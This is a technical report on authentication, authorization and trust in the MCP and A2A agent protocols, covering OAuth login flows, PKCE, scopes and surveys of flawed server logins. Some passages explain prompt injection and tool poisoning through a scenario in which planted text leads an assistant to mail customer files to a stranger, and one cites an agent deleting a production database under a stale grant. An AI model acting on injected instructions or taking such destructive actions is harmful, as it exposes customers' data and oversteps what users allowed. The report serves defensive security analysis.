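# Permission and Trust in Agent Interoperability Protocols

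## The protocols, the parties and the kinds of trust

Agent interoperability protocols are published rules for connecting AI agents to tools, data and other agents from different companies. An AI agent is a language model plus software that carries out the actions the model selects, such as opening a file or sending a message. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an AI application discover and call outside tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent find another and give it a task. The Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the nonprofit Linux Foundation, now hosts both.

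### Why shared protocols arose

Before such protocols existed, developers had to write and maintain a separate connector for each application and tool they joined. If m applications each need n tools, that takes up to m × n connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the rules once, so developers need only m + n implementations. Ten applications and fifty tools would need up to 500 connectors without a shared protocol, but 60 implementations with one. Connections between agents multiply in the same way, since twenty agents form 190 pairs. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that engineers in supply chain and financial services kept meeting this problem, and that the cost lay in the integrations rather than in the agents.

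Replacing hand-written connectors with a shared protocol changes who has to trust whom. A developer who writes a connector usually knows the systems at both ends. With a shared protocol, an application can connect to a server that its developers have never seen, and the application's model will choose tools by reading descriptions that the server's author wrote.

### MCP: history and adoption

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces MCP to the summer of 2024, when Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released it as open source on 25 November 2024. MCP began as a way for one desktop application to talk to a server process on the same computer, and many early servers ran locally with no authorization (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). That was tolerable on a single machine, but much less so once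 companies put servers on the internet. The March 2025 revision introduced remote servers and authorization rules together. Revisions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28.

The MCP project adopted formal governance in July 2025, with a procedure that lets anyone propose changes. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported 10,000 active servers at the time.

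MCP use has grown very fast since then. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put downloads of its software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, at more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds repeatedly fetch the same package. Tool calls are a closer measure, and those from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Without the January figure, however, the absolute volume can't be calculated.

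There are many MCP servers, but installs are concentrated on a few. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counted 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official registry. It could measure installs for 24,806 of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of the measured total. Claude's own directory had just over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Most of the servers an agent could reach have probably had few outside readers.

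### A2A: history and adoption

Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took over the project on 23 June that year (Linux Foundation, 2025). The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, where it is a Growth Stage project (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

A2A's adoption is harder to judge. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms. But an organisation can support a standard without using it, and Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) counts only 5 of 22 AI firms as users. Some deployments are nevertheless large. For example, Huawei has made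 A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside individual apps.

### Neighbouring protocols

Four other names recur in the literature, including the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora. ANP aims at an open network in which agents use decentralised identifiers, a web standard, to prove their identity without a central registry. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats by exchanging "protocol documents". In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) place both among the few protocols that have moved past the concept stage and begun to be integrated in practice. They found no rigorous security assessment of either, and they note that Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate.

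The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) was IBM's format for structured messages between agents. It merged into A2A in August 2025, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) still analyses it as a separate protocol. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides proof that a user authorised an agent's purchase. In April 2026, Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, whose payments working group is turning it into a specification (FIDO Alliance, 2026). According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2, released with the donation, covers purchases that an agent makes while the user is away, following instructions given beforehand.

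### One MCP tool call

This report uses one example from here on. A firm gives its employees an AI assistant that reads the firm's customer records through one MCP server and sends mail through another. The assistant delegates invoice checks over A2A to an agent run by an outside company.

In MCP, the assistant application is the host. The host contains two clients, which are small connectors that each maintain the link to one server. "Client" here always means software, not a customer of the firm.

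1. The client for the file server requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts.
2. The host puts that list in front of the language model, along with the employee's question.
3. The model produces a structured request: the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The model has no connection to the server and can only output text.
4. The host decides whether to run the request, in some cases after asking the employee, and passes it to the client.
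5. The client sends the call to the file server with an access token, a credential that shows what the client may do.
6. The server checks the token, fetches the contract from the firm's storage and returns the text.
7. The host adds the text to what the model has in view, and the model either answers or selects another tool.

Earlier revisions of the Model Context Protocol required an opening handshake and a session, which tied a client to one running copy of a server. The current revision, 2026-07-28, removed both (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now contains the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities, so any copy of the server can handle it. A header also contains the tool's name, so a gateway (a checkpoint between client and server) can allow or refuse the call without opening the rest of the message. The client's name is only a label that its developer chose,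 so a separate login procedure establishes who is calling.

### One A2A task

Now the employee asks the assistant to check a supplier's invoice. The assistant becomes the A2A client, and the outside company's agent is the A2A server, or remote agent. The assistant first fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a document that gives its identity, skills, address and login requirements. It then obtains any credential the card requires and sends a message with the invoice attached. The remote agent can reply at once or, if the job takes longer, open a task with its own identifier and a state that the assistant can follow. The task may pause while the remote agent waits for more information or authorization. The task ends with an artifact, the A2A term for a finished product, which here is a list of discrepancies.

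Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, use the example of a restaurant to distinguish the two protocols. The restaurant's manager agent checks stock through MCP and arranges deliveries with suppliers' agents through A2A. With an MCP tool, the client knows the inputs and outputs in advance, and the host controls the connection. A remote agent decides for itself how to do the work, which may involve private information or several tools of its own, and the client sees none of this. The firm in the example therefore knows what it sent to the invoice checker and what came back, but has to trust the checker about everything in between.

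### Access tokens and OAuth's four roles

Both protocols take most of their permission mechanisms from OAuth, a web standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account through an access token, without handing over the password. A token can carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read", and an audience, which is the server the token is valid for.

OAuth distinguishes four roles. The resource owner is the person or organisation with the right to grant access. The client is the program that wants access. The authorization server checks the owner's identity and consent, then issues the token. The resource server holds the data and accepts or rejects the token. In the running example the roles fall out like this:

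| Party | Protocol role | OAuth role |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, acting for the firm | User | Resource owner |
| Assistant application | MCP host; A2A client | Client, towards the invoice checker |
| The assistant's two connectors | MCP clients | Clients |
| File server and mail server | MCP servers | Resource servers |
| Login service | None | Authorization server |
| Outside invoice checker | A2A server (remote agent) | Resource server |

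The table has no row for the language model. The model selects the calls, but OAuth does not define a role for it, and a token contains no evidence of why the model selected one call over another.

### Three questions about trust

Saying that the firm "trusts" the invoice checker could mean at least three things: that the firm has confirmed the checker's identity, that it permits the checker to do certain things, or that it believes the checker's description of itself. Confirming identity is called authentication, and granting permission is called authorization. Checking a self-description has no equally settled name, which may be part of why people assume that a login takes care of it.

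Suppose the invoice checker's Agent Card has a valid digital signature. The firm can then be confident that the outside company published the card and that nobody has altered it since. The firm must still decide what the agent may see, and it grants access to invoices but not payroll. Suppose also that the card advertises checks against current tax rules, but the company last updated its rules two years ago. The description is then false, even though the firm has identified the right agent and given it the right permission. Conversely, a stranger's agent can describe its skills accurately and still have no reason to see the firm's invoices.

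People who deploy these systems report the same gaps. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade article, Kevin Paige, chief information security officor at C1.ai, compares MCP and A2A to dial tones. They connect agents to tools and to one another, but neither settles who has the right to place the call. On consumer websites, often either the company blocks a person's agent or the agent signs in as that person and can do everything the person can. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* proposes graded permissions instead.

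Identity can also involve more than one party. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, put three specialist agents behind A2A and found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking. A remote agent can therefore authenticate the assistant that calls it without knowing which employee is behind the request. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* adds that the protocol did not carry enough about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it, but that the team would still choose A2A again.

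### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Even correct answers to all three questions don't prevent prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The injected text may be in a web page, an email or a client file. When it is in a tool's definition, researchers call this tool poisoning.

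The harm that follows is usually a confused deputy problem, which is much older than language models. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after a case involving a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user without access to those records named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

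The assistant in the running example is a deputy of this kind. It is allowed to read customer files and send mail because employees need both. Suppose someone outside the firm gets a document into a customer's folder, the document contains an instruction aimed at the model, and the assistant follows it by mailing the folder to a stranger. Both servers are genuine, both tokens are valid for what the assistant does with them, and both tools work as described. The mail server has no grounds to refuse, because it would receive the same request if an employee wanted the folder sent.

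## Authentication in MCP: establishing who is calling

The assistant in the running example used two valid tokens when it mailed a customer's folder to a stranger. It had obtained them earlier through a login flow that MCP takes from OAuth. The flow identifies both callers, the employee who signs in and the program that will act for the employee. This flow applies to servers that a client reaches over the web.

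### The login flow, step by step

Suppose the employee connects the assistant to the file server for the first time. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specifies the following order of steps for the 2026-07-28 revision.

1. The client sends a request without a token, and the file server refuses it with the status code 401, "Unauthorized". The refusal keeps callers without a token away from the tools. It usually also contains the address of a document about the server's login arrangements, so the employee doesn't have to configure anything beforehand.
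2. The client fetches that document, which must name at least one authorization server, here the firm's login service. If the refusal contained no address, the client tries standard locations on the file server. It then fetches the login service's own metadata, a list of its addresses and capabilities. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the "issuer" in that metadata, meaning the login service's official identifier, must be identical to the identifier from which the client worked out where to look. Without this check, a client could accept a document from an attacker's site that claimed to describe an honest login service.
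3. The client obtains a client ID, which tells the login service which program is asking. The login service uses it to show the employee a name and to look up the addresses to which it may send the result.
4. The client opens the employee's browser at the login service. The employee signs in there and approves or refuses the access. The password goes only to the login service, so the assistant can't leak it. The login service must also compare the return address in the request with those on file for that client, and accept only an exact match. Otherwise an attacker could have the result of a genuine login delivered elsewhere.
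5. The browser returns to the client with an authorization code, a temporary value that the client can exchange once for an access token. The client confirms which authorization server the code came from, then makes the exchange. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects this step, so that a stolen code is useless by itself.
6. The client sends the token with every request, in a header and never in the web address. The file server checks that the token is still valid and that the login service issued it for this particular server. An expired or invalid token gets the same 401 refusal as no token at all.

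PKCE relies on a one-way function. Before opening the browser, the client generates a random secret v, the verifier, and computes a challenge c = SHA-256(v). The browser request contains c but not v, and the login service stores c alongside the code it issues. To redeem the code, the client must send v. The login service hashes the value it receives and issues a token only if the result equals c. Someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser doesn't have v and can't feasibly work it out from c.

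An older variant, "plain", sets c equal to v, so anyone who sees the first request already has the secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* therefore requires clients to use the hashed variant if they are technically able to. Clients must also refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list PKCE support. MCP depends on PKCE more than many web logins do, because an MCP client often runs on the user's computer, where it can't keep a permanent secret.

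PKCE doesn't protect a token that an attacker steals after the exchange. Whoever holds the token can make requests that look legitimate to the server. The defenses are to store tokens securely and have them expire quickly. A client may also hold a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without sending the employee back to the login page. If a client can't keep a secret, the authorization server must replace its refresh token each time the client uses it.

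### Three ways for a client to get an identity

In the third step, under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client uses a pre-registered ID if it has one. Otherwise it uses a metadata document if the authorization server supports them or, failing that, dynamic registration. If none of these works, it asks the user to enter the client details.

With pre-registration, someone arranges the client ID in advance. This suits the firm in the example, which chose the assistant and runs the login service, but not an assistant that must connect to servers unknown to its developers. Slides from the IETF, the body that maintains many internet standards, list MCP clients and apps for self-hosted services as cases where the two sides have no prior relationship, so nobody can register the client beforehand.

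A Client ID Metadata Document solves this by making the client ID a web address. The client's developer publishes a short document there with the client's ID, name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the document and checks that the ID inside exactly matches the address and that the return address in the request is on the list. Trust therefore depends on control of a web domain. Under the proposal that added these documents to the Model Context Protocol, an operator can accept any client with such a document or only clients from domains it trusts.

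The client ID is public, so an impostor can put it in a request. The list of return addresses protects the real client, because the authorization server will send the code only to an address on that list. This works well for a client that runs on a website. A desktop program, however, often receives its code at "localhost", which means the computer it is running on, and other programs there may be able to listen at the same address. Metadata documents alone can't prevent this, so authorization servers must show the user the hostname of the return address and should add a warning when a client lists only local ones.

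Dynamic registration also serves clients and servers with no prior relationship. The client sends its name and redirect URIs to a registration endpoint and immediately gets a new ID. In March 2025 the protocol's maintainers strongly recommended it, arguing that clients can't know every server in advance and that manual registration would put users off.

| | Metadata document | Pre-registration | Dynamic registration |
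|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the client's details | A document on the developer's website | An arrangement made in advance | The client's own registration request |
| Basis for trusting them | Control of the web domain | The prior relationship | None, unless the operator adds checks |
| If the authorization server changes | The same ID still works | The client should report an error | The client must register again |
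| Status in 2026-07-28 | Recommended | Supported, and first choice where available | Deprecated |

Dynamic registration lets an unknown client supply both its name and its redirect URI, but the authorization server has no domain to check them against. The server also has to store the registrations it accepts. Auth0, which sells login services, describes the method as stateful, complex and costly to operate. Metadata documents are as convenient but need no registration record, and the MCP maintainers called them "a better default option for this scenario".

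The July 2026 revision accordingly deprecated dynamic registration. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so dynamic registration will remain in the specification until at least July 2027. Authorization servers that don't support metadata documents still need it.

The same revision ties stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them. If the file server switches to a new login service, the assistant must not send the old service's credentials to the new one. A client ID from a metadata document is exempt because it contains no secret and any authorization server can look it up.

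### The issuer check

An assistant connected to twenty MCP servers may deal with nearly as many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to send it an authorization code that an honest authorization server issued. The client mistakes one authorization server for another, even though each message can look normal.

The defence is for the authorization server to put its issuer identifier, in a field called iss, into the response that contains the code. The client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. When the response comes back, the client applies one of four rules before it sends the code anywhere:

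| Server's metadata announces iss | iss in the response | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer and rejects a mismatch |
| Yes | Absent | Rejects the response |
| No | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer and rejects a mismatch |
| No | Absent | Proceeds |

Rejecting the second case stops an attacker from bypassing the check by omitting the identifier. The third case allows for authorization servers that have started to send iss but haven't yet updated their metadata. The comparison is character for character, so even an extra trailing slash counts as a mismatch. After a mismatch, the client must not display any error message from the response, since the attacker may have written it.

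The fourth case accommodates existing systems. Authorization servers currently "should" send the identifier but do not have to, and this check does not protect a client if the server neither announces nor sends it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol expect a later version to have clients reject responses without the identifier. They consider mix-ups more common in MCP than elsewhere because one client typically connects to many servers.

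The check also depends on the second step of the login flow. If the client accepted a false metadata document and recorded the wrong issuer from it, the comparison will confirm that issuer.

People who run corporate logins will already know these practices. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that the July changes make explicit the trust relationships in established OAuth practice. That seems right for the issuer check, which comes from an existing OAuth standard. Because the changes draw on established practice, a firm can often meet the new requirements with login software it already has.

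### How the login rules changed

MCP's initial revision, from November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of the core specification, and clients and servers could agree on their own methods (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

The March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 and required PKCE for all clients. Model Context Protocol (2025) illustrated it with an MCP server that also acted as the authorization server, though the two could be separate. A developer who followed that example to offer a simple file tool also had to handle user logins and issue tokens. Clients found the login address by removing the path from the MCP server's web address, on the assumption that the two shared a domain.

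In June 2025 the maintainers separated the two roles, leaving MCP servers as OAuth resource servers only. Each server now had to publish a metadata document naming its authorization server. Parecki (2025), who also worked on the standard for that document, summarized the change as removing token issuance and user authentication from MCP servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) also required clients to state which server they wanted a token for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining usable tokens.

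The November 2025 revision made metadata documents the recommended way to identify a client and kept dynamic registration as an option. It also added discovery through OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, and a fallback for refusals that contain no pointer to the login document (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The July 2026 revision added the issuer check and the rule about reusing credentials, and deprecated dynamic registration. A smaller change requires clients that register dynamically to declare whether they are web or native applications, because some authorization servers defaulted to "web" and rejected a desktop program's local return address.

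Deployed software lags behind these revisions. Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version in January as more widely implemented than the November one. A client that follows the current rules will therefore have to connect to authorization servers built for older ones, and the fourth row of the issuer table will probably apply often for some time.

### What the login flow leaves open

A server can follow the specification without any login, because authorization is optional in the current revision, as it was in March 2025 and November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025). Web-based servers that support authorization "should" follow the OAuth flow, but clients and servers may also negotiate their own arrangements (Model Context Protocol, 2025). These can include static API keys, which work like a password for a program. An operator gives the key to a user, who pastes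 it into the client. The server can then recognise the account, but there is no standard consent page.

Local servers follow different rules. A host starts one on the user's own computer and communicates with it through the operating system's standard input and output, so there is no web request to refuse. The server takes its credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts. This is reasonable if the user trusts the program. But *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that a local server runs with the user's identity and inherits access to the user's files. If the server is malicious, no login step prevents it from reaching those files.

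For remote servers, the flow also works in only one direction, identifying the caller to the server. The client's encrypted web connection confirms that it has reached a particular domain, but not that whoever runs the domain is honest. An employee can sign in to a malicious server with a valid account, through an honest authorization server, and every check will pass. The malicious server can then send the model false or harmful tool descriptions. The group that discusses authorization for MCP lists server identity, provenance and trust signals as outside its scope, and leaves them to separate work on registries and server descriptions.

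Requiring a login can make such a server harder to detect. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to scan public servers for poisoned tool definitions. Of the 76 servers Sohail could reach, 63 required a login before they would list their tools, so the scanner could not read them. Another six failed to connect properly. The remaining seven passed the scan, but that is too few to tell us much about the rest. A firm that wants to inspect a server's tools before trusting it may have to log in first.

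### How many servers require login

The largest direct survey is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected devices and services, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one MCP's opening handshake and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found one false positive.

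Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, the method that the specification describes, and 2,312 (29.00%) used static tokens or API keys.

An open server may be harmless if, for example, it serves only public weather data. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the exposure, and it received a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw.

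In a newer count, Padilla searched eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but this group includes servers that require an API key as well as those with no login. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, the sum of their open servers and those with static credentials. The remaining gap may come from the sample, because Padilla tested as an outsider without credentials, and such a tester can more easily test servers that let outsiders in. The two figures therefore don't establish a trend.

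Padilla found 687 tools across the confirmed servers that could run operating-system commands without access controls. The set of servers changes quickly. Of the 464 confirmed in the third of four measurement runs, 41.6% were gone by the fourth, about three days later. Censys, another internet search engine, had found more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026, so 414 servers are a small part of what was online.

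In Sohail's much smaller sample, by contrast, 63 of 76 reachable servers required login. Most of these came from Smithery, a commercial directory that also hosts servers and puts a shared OAuth login in front of them. Of the 56 reachable Smithery servers, 53 required login and none was open. Of the 20 reachable servers from the official registry, 10 required login and 7 were open. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, well before the paper appeared, and describes OAuth as mandatory for hosted servers, a claim the specification does not support. Even so, the contrast between the two groups suggests that a hosting company's default settings can raise login rates more than the specification has, although developers who care about security may also be more likely to choose such a host.

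The best available estimate is that around 40% of servers openly visible on the internet require no login. It doesn't apply to company servers behind firewalls, which the search engines can't reach, and it may miss servers behind content delivery networks. None of these studies weights servers by use. Installs are concentrated on a few servers, so the share of tool calls that reach a server without a login could be very different from the share of servers without one. A repeat of the survey would need another way to recognise servers, because the July revision removed the handshake that Zhou and colleagues relied on.

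### Flaws in deployed OAuth logins

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether servers had implemented OAuth correctly. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, which the researchers needed in order to test without registering by hand each time. After they removed duplicates, broken servers and those behind strict company access controls, 119 remained. Each of these had at least one flaw, for a total of 325. The researchers confirmed each flaw by hand, using their own accounts, and did not take over anyone else's.

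The most common flaws each correspond to a missing check in the login flow:

| Missing or weak check | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Restricting the return addresses that an anonymous client may register | 114 (95.8%) |
| Insisting on PKCE in its hashed form | 81 (68.1%) |
| Showing the user the return address before consent | 72 (60.5%) |
| Matching the return address to the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
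| Confirming that the client ID was ever registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Refusing a code that a client has already used | 6 (5.0%) |

Several of these weaknesses can let an attacker take over an account, especially when combined. If an authorization server sends codes to an unapproved address and doesn't require PKCE, whoever receives a code can exchange it for a token. The victim still has to open a link and approve the request, but the login page they see is genuine.

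The 100% figure covers only the 119 servers studied, so it doesn't show that every MCP login is faulty. The researchers selected these servers because they support dynamic registration, and the flaw at the top of the table can only occur in servers that do. The sample also leaves out servers with strict company access controls, which may well be better run.

Faulty OAuth is common outside MCP too. *OAuch*, a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen that Zhou and colleagues cite, found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Weakening PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it. The MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues studied did worse on PKCE. Open registration, however, is more specific to MCP, and seven of the nine CVE numbers from their study concern it.

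Authentication can also fail after login. The same paper cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization for later tool calls without checking who is making them. A server can then carry out one person's request under another person's authorization, even if the original login was handled correctly.

Zhou and colleagues reported the flaws with practical security impact to the companies affected, and several confirmed them. The proposed fixes for operators include limiting which return addresses a client may register, moving to metadata documents, and rejecting any login request without a hashed PKCE challenge. That last check has to happen on the authorization server. MCP requires clients to refuse servers without PKCE support, but that doesn't help when a server advertises PKCE without enforcing it, because the attacker prepares the login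 request and can leave out the challenge.

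## Scopes and audiences: what an access token permits

After the login service identifies the employee and the client, it issues a token with two limits on what the assistant can do with it: the token's scopes, such as "files:read", and its audience, the one server that may accept it.

Write A for the token's audience, S for its set of scopes and R(o) for the scopes that an operation o requires. A server r should carry out o only if

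r ∈ A and R(o) ⊆ S.

Some scopes imply others, as when "admin" covers everything "read" allows. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to account for this, so S also includes the implied scopes.

A token needs both a scope and an audience. Suppose the firm's login service also issues tokens for a personnel server, where "files:read" happens to be the name for access to staff records. If tokens had only scopes, the assistant's token for contracts would also open the staff records, and whoever runs one server could use the tokens it receives at another. A token with only an audience would work only at the file server, but it would allow overwriting and deleting files there as well as reading them.

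### Keeping a token at one server

When an authorization server issues tokens for several servers, the client needs a way to specify which one it wants to access. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines request parameters for this, called resource indicators. An MCP client must put the MCP server's standard web address in the "resource" parameter both when it opens the browser to request authorization and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token.

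The client must send the parameter even if the authorization server ignores it. The Model Context Protocol allows for this case by describing the benefit as available "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". The receiving server's check therefore matters more. An MCP server must reject any token that doesn't name it in the audience, unless it can confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it. If the firm's login service issues general-purpose tokens with no audience, a file server that follows this rule may have to turn away a legitimate employee. A file server that skips the check would accept the token, and the firm might never notice that the protection was missing.

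The rule also covers servers that call other services. If the file server stores the firm's contracts at an outside storage company, it is a resource server to the assistant and an OAuth client to the storage company. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 OAuth servers they tested were also clients of an outside service. MCP forbids such a server from forwarding the assistant's token to the storage company, a practice called token passthrough, even though that would be the simplest design. The server must instead use a separate token from the storage company's own authorization server.

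Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. If the storage company accepted the assistant's token, a client could use it there directly, bypassing the file server's rate limits and request checks. The storage company's logs could also attribute requests to the wrong caller, making incidents harder to investigate. An attacker who broke into one service could use the tokens found there at all the others. The ban applies even to a server that only relays requests, because its operator may need to add controls later.

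### A refused write, with real values

The assistant first contacts the file server without a token, so the server refuses the request and specifies the scope it requires, "files:read". The employee approves that permission, and the login service issues a token with the file server as its audience. Later the employee asks the assistant to correct a date in a contract, which requires a second scope, "files:write". Model Context Protocol uses both scope names in its examples.

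| Request | Scopes on the token | Scope required | Server's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the contract | files:read | files:read | The text |
| Save the corrected contract | files:read | files:write | 403, with a challenge naming files:write |
| Save it again after a new approval | files:read, files:write | files:write | Saved |
| Send mail with the same token | files:read, files:write | mail:send | 401 from the mail server: wrong audience |

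The status code 403, "Forbidden", means that the client's token is genuine but insufficient, unlike the 401 that starts the login flow. The 403 response should also contain the error "insufficient_scope" and all the scopes that the operation needs. If it lists only some of them, the employee could face several approval pages for one save.

The client then starts what MCP calls step-up authorization. It computes the union of the scopes it has previously requested and those in the challenge:

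{files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}

The client sends the employee back to the login service with that combined request. If the employee approves, it receives a new token and retries the save. After a few failures, the client must treat the refusal as permanent.

### Why clients keep their old scopes

The specification didn't state the union of scopes until July 2026, though it looks like an obvious step. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test that WunderGraph, a company that sells API software, ran on its server with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript library. The client read an employee record without trouble, but when it tried to change one, the browser kept opening for a new approval.

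The library had replaced the old scope with the new one, so its second token had "employees:write" but no longer "employees:read". The next read failed and triggered another login, which lost the write permission. Under the rules then in force, clients were to treat the scopes in a challenge as "authoritative for satisfying the current request". A developer could reasonably take those scopes to be the complete list to request. Servers, however, were advised to repeat the permissions a client already had.

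Soormally objected that a server would then have to track each client's history, and that a challenge would no longer describe the operation that prompted it. Under the proposed fix, servers would name only the permissions the operation needs, and clients would accumulate them. The July 2026 revision adopted this approach. Tabata connects the change to long-running agent work, in which an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another permission and must keep the ones it already has.

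Some clients may not offer step‑up consent. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported in February that the only way to approve an extra permission was to log out completely and start again. This is one report about one version, but it shows why a server's developer might be tempted to request every permission at the start.

### How far this is least privilege

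Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. MCP directs clients to follow it. The first two rows of the table are a fair example, since the assistant could read contracts but not change them.

After the correction, the assistant keeps "files:write" for whatever it does next, because the step-up flow adds scopes but has no step for removing them. A short token lifetime limits this only slightly if the client can renew its token without a new approval. The union also includes scopes that the client requested but did not receive. Under a literal reading, a permission the employee refused in the morning will appear again in the afternoon's request.

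WorkOS's *MCP* describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database, using an administrator scope that the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and has the right audience and scope, so the call proceeds. The protocol has a standard way for a server to demand more permissions, but none for it to demand fresh confirmation that the user is still there. WorkOS sells login software and so has an interest in highlighting this gap, but the gap does follow from the protocol's current rules.

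A second rule widens the first request. If the server's initial refusal names no scope, the client should request every scope in the server's published list, "scopes_supported", and leave the scope out only if there is no such list. A general-purpose client lacks specialist knowledge of subjects such as invoices or contracts, so it can't determine which of a server's permissions a task will need. Requesting them all leaves the decision to the authorization server and the user, and avoids repeated interruptions.

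The official guidance describes this as consistent with least privilege, which is true only if the published list is short. The specification intends the list to contain the minimum scopes for basic functions, with the client obtaining any others through step-up. But the same guidance counts publishing every possible scope among developers' common mistakes. It describes an attacker stealing a token with broad permissions because the server listed every scope and the client, following the rules, requested them all. The consent page is not a reliable way to narrow the request either, since the guidance warns that users abandon pages with too many permissions.

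The server's developers largely decide how narrow a token can be. They choose the scopes, the published list and the contents of each challenge. For challenges, the guidance offers three approaches: include only the scopes the operation needs, add related scopes that are often used with them, or include a larger set that the server expects the client to need soon. It recommends the second because it reduces the number of approval pages. It also warns against bundling unrelated permissions to avoid future prompts, but leaves developers to decide what counts as related.

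The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), says implementations that require a login often fail to distinguish between permission to read, create, update and delete. Most of the servers Padilla tested had no OAuth, so they had no scopes to narrow. Some of these servers used fixed tokens instead, but in the cases Padilla reported to developers, the tokens were often predictable or empty.

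### When there is no smallest permission

Even a careful developer may find that a task has no single "least privilege." In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined Microsoft's and Google's published tables of the operations each permission allows. Xu measured a grant, which is a set of scopes, by its reach, which is the set of all operations it allows. A grant is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no other sufficient grant's reach is a strict subset of its own.

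On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had at least two minimal grants, neither of which contained the other. On Google, 3.2% of tasks did. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages describe the two catalogues and not how often working agents meet the problem.

One Google task was to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, a database service. Either of two scopes is sufficient. The scope "bigquery" allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, and "cloud-platform.read-only" allows 565, of which Xu counted 61 as changing something. The first allows fewer operations, but the second can do less damage to data, so the better choice depends on whether the firm worries more about disclosure or alteration. MCP's rule about broader scopes implying narrower ones doesn't help here, because neither scope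 implies the other.

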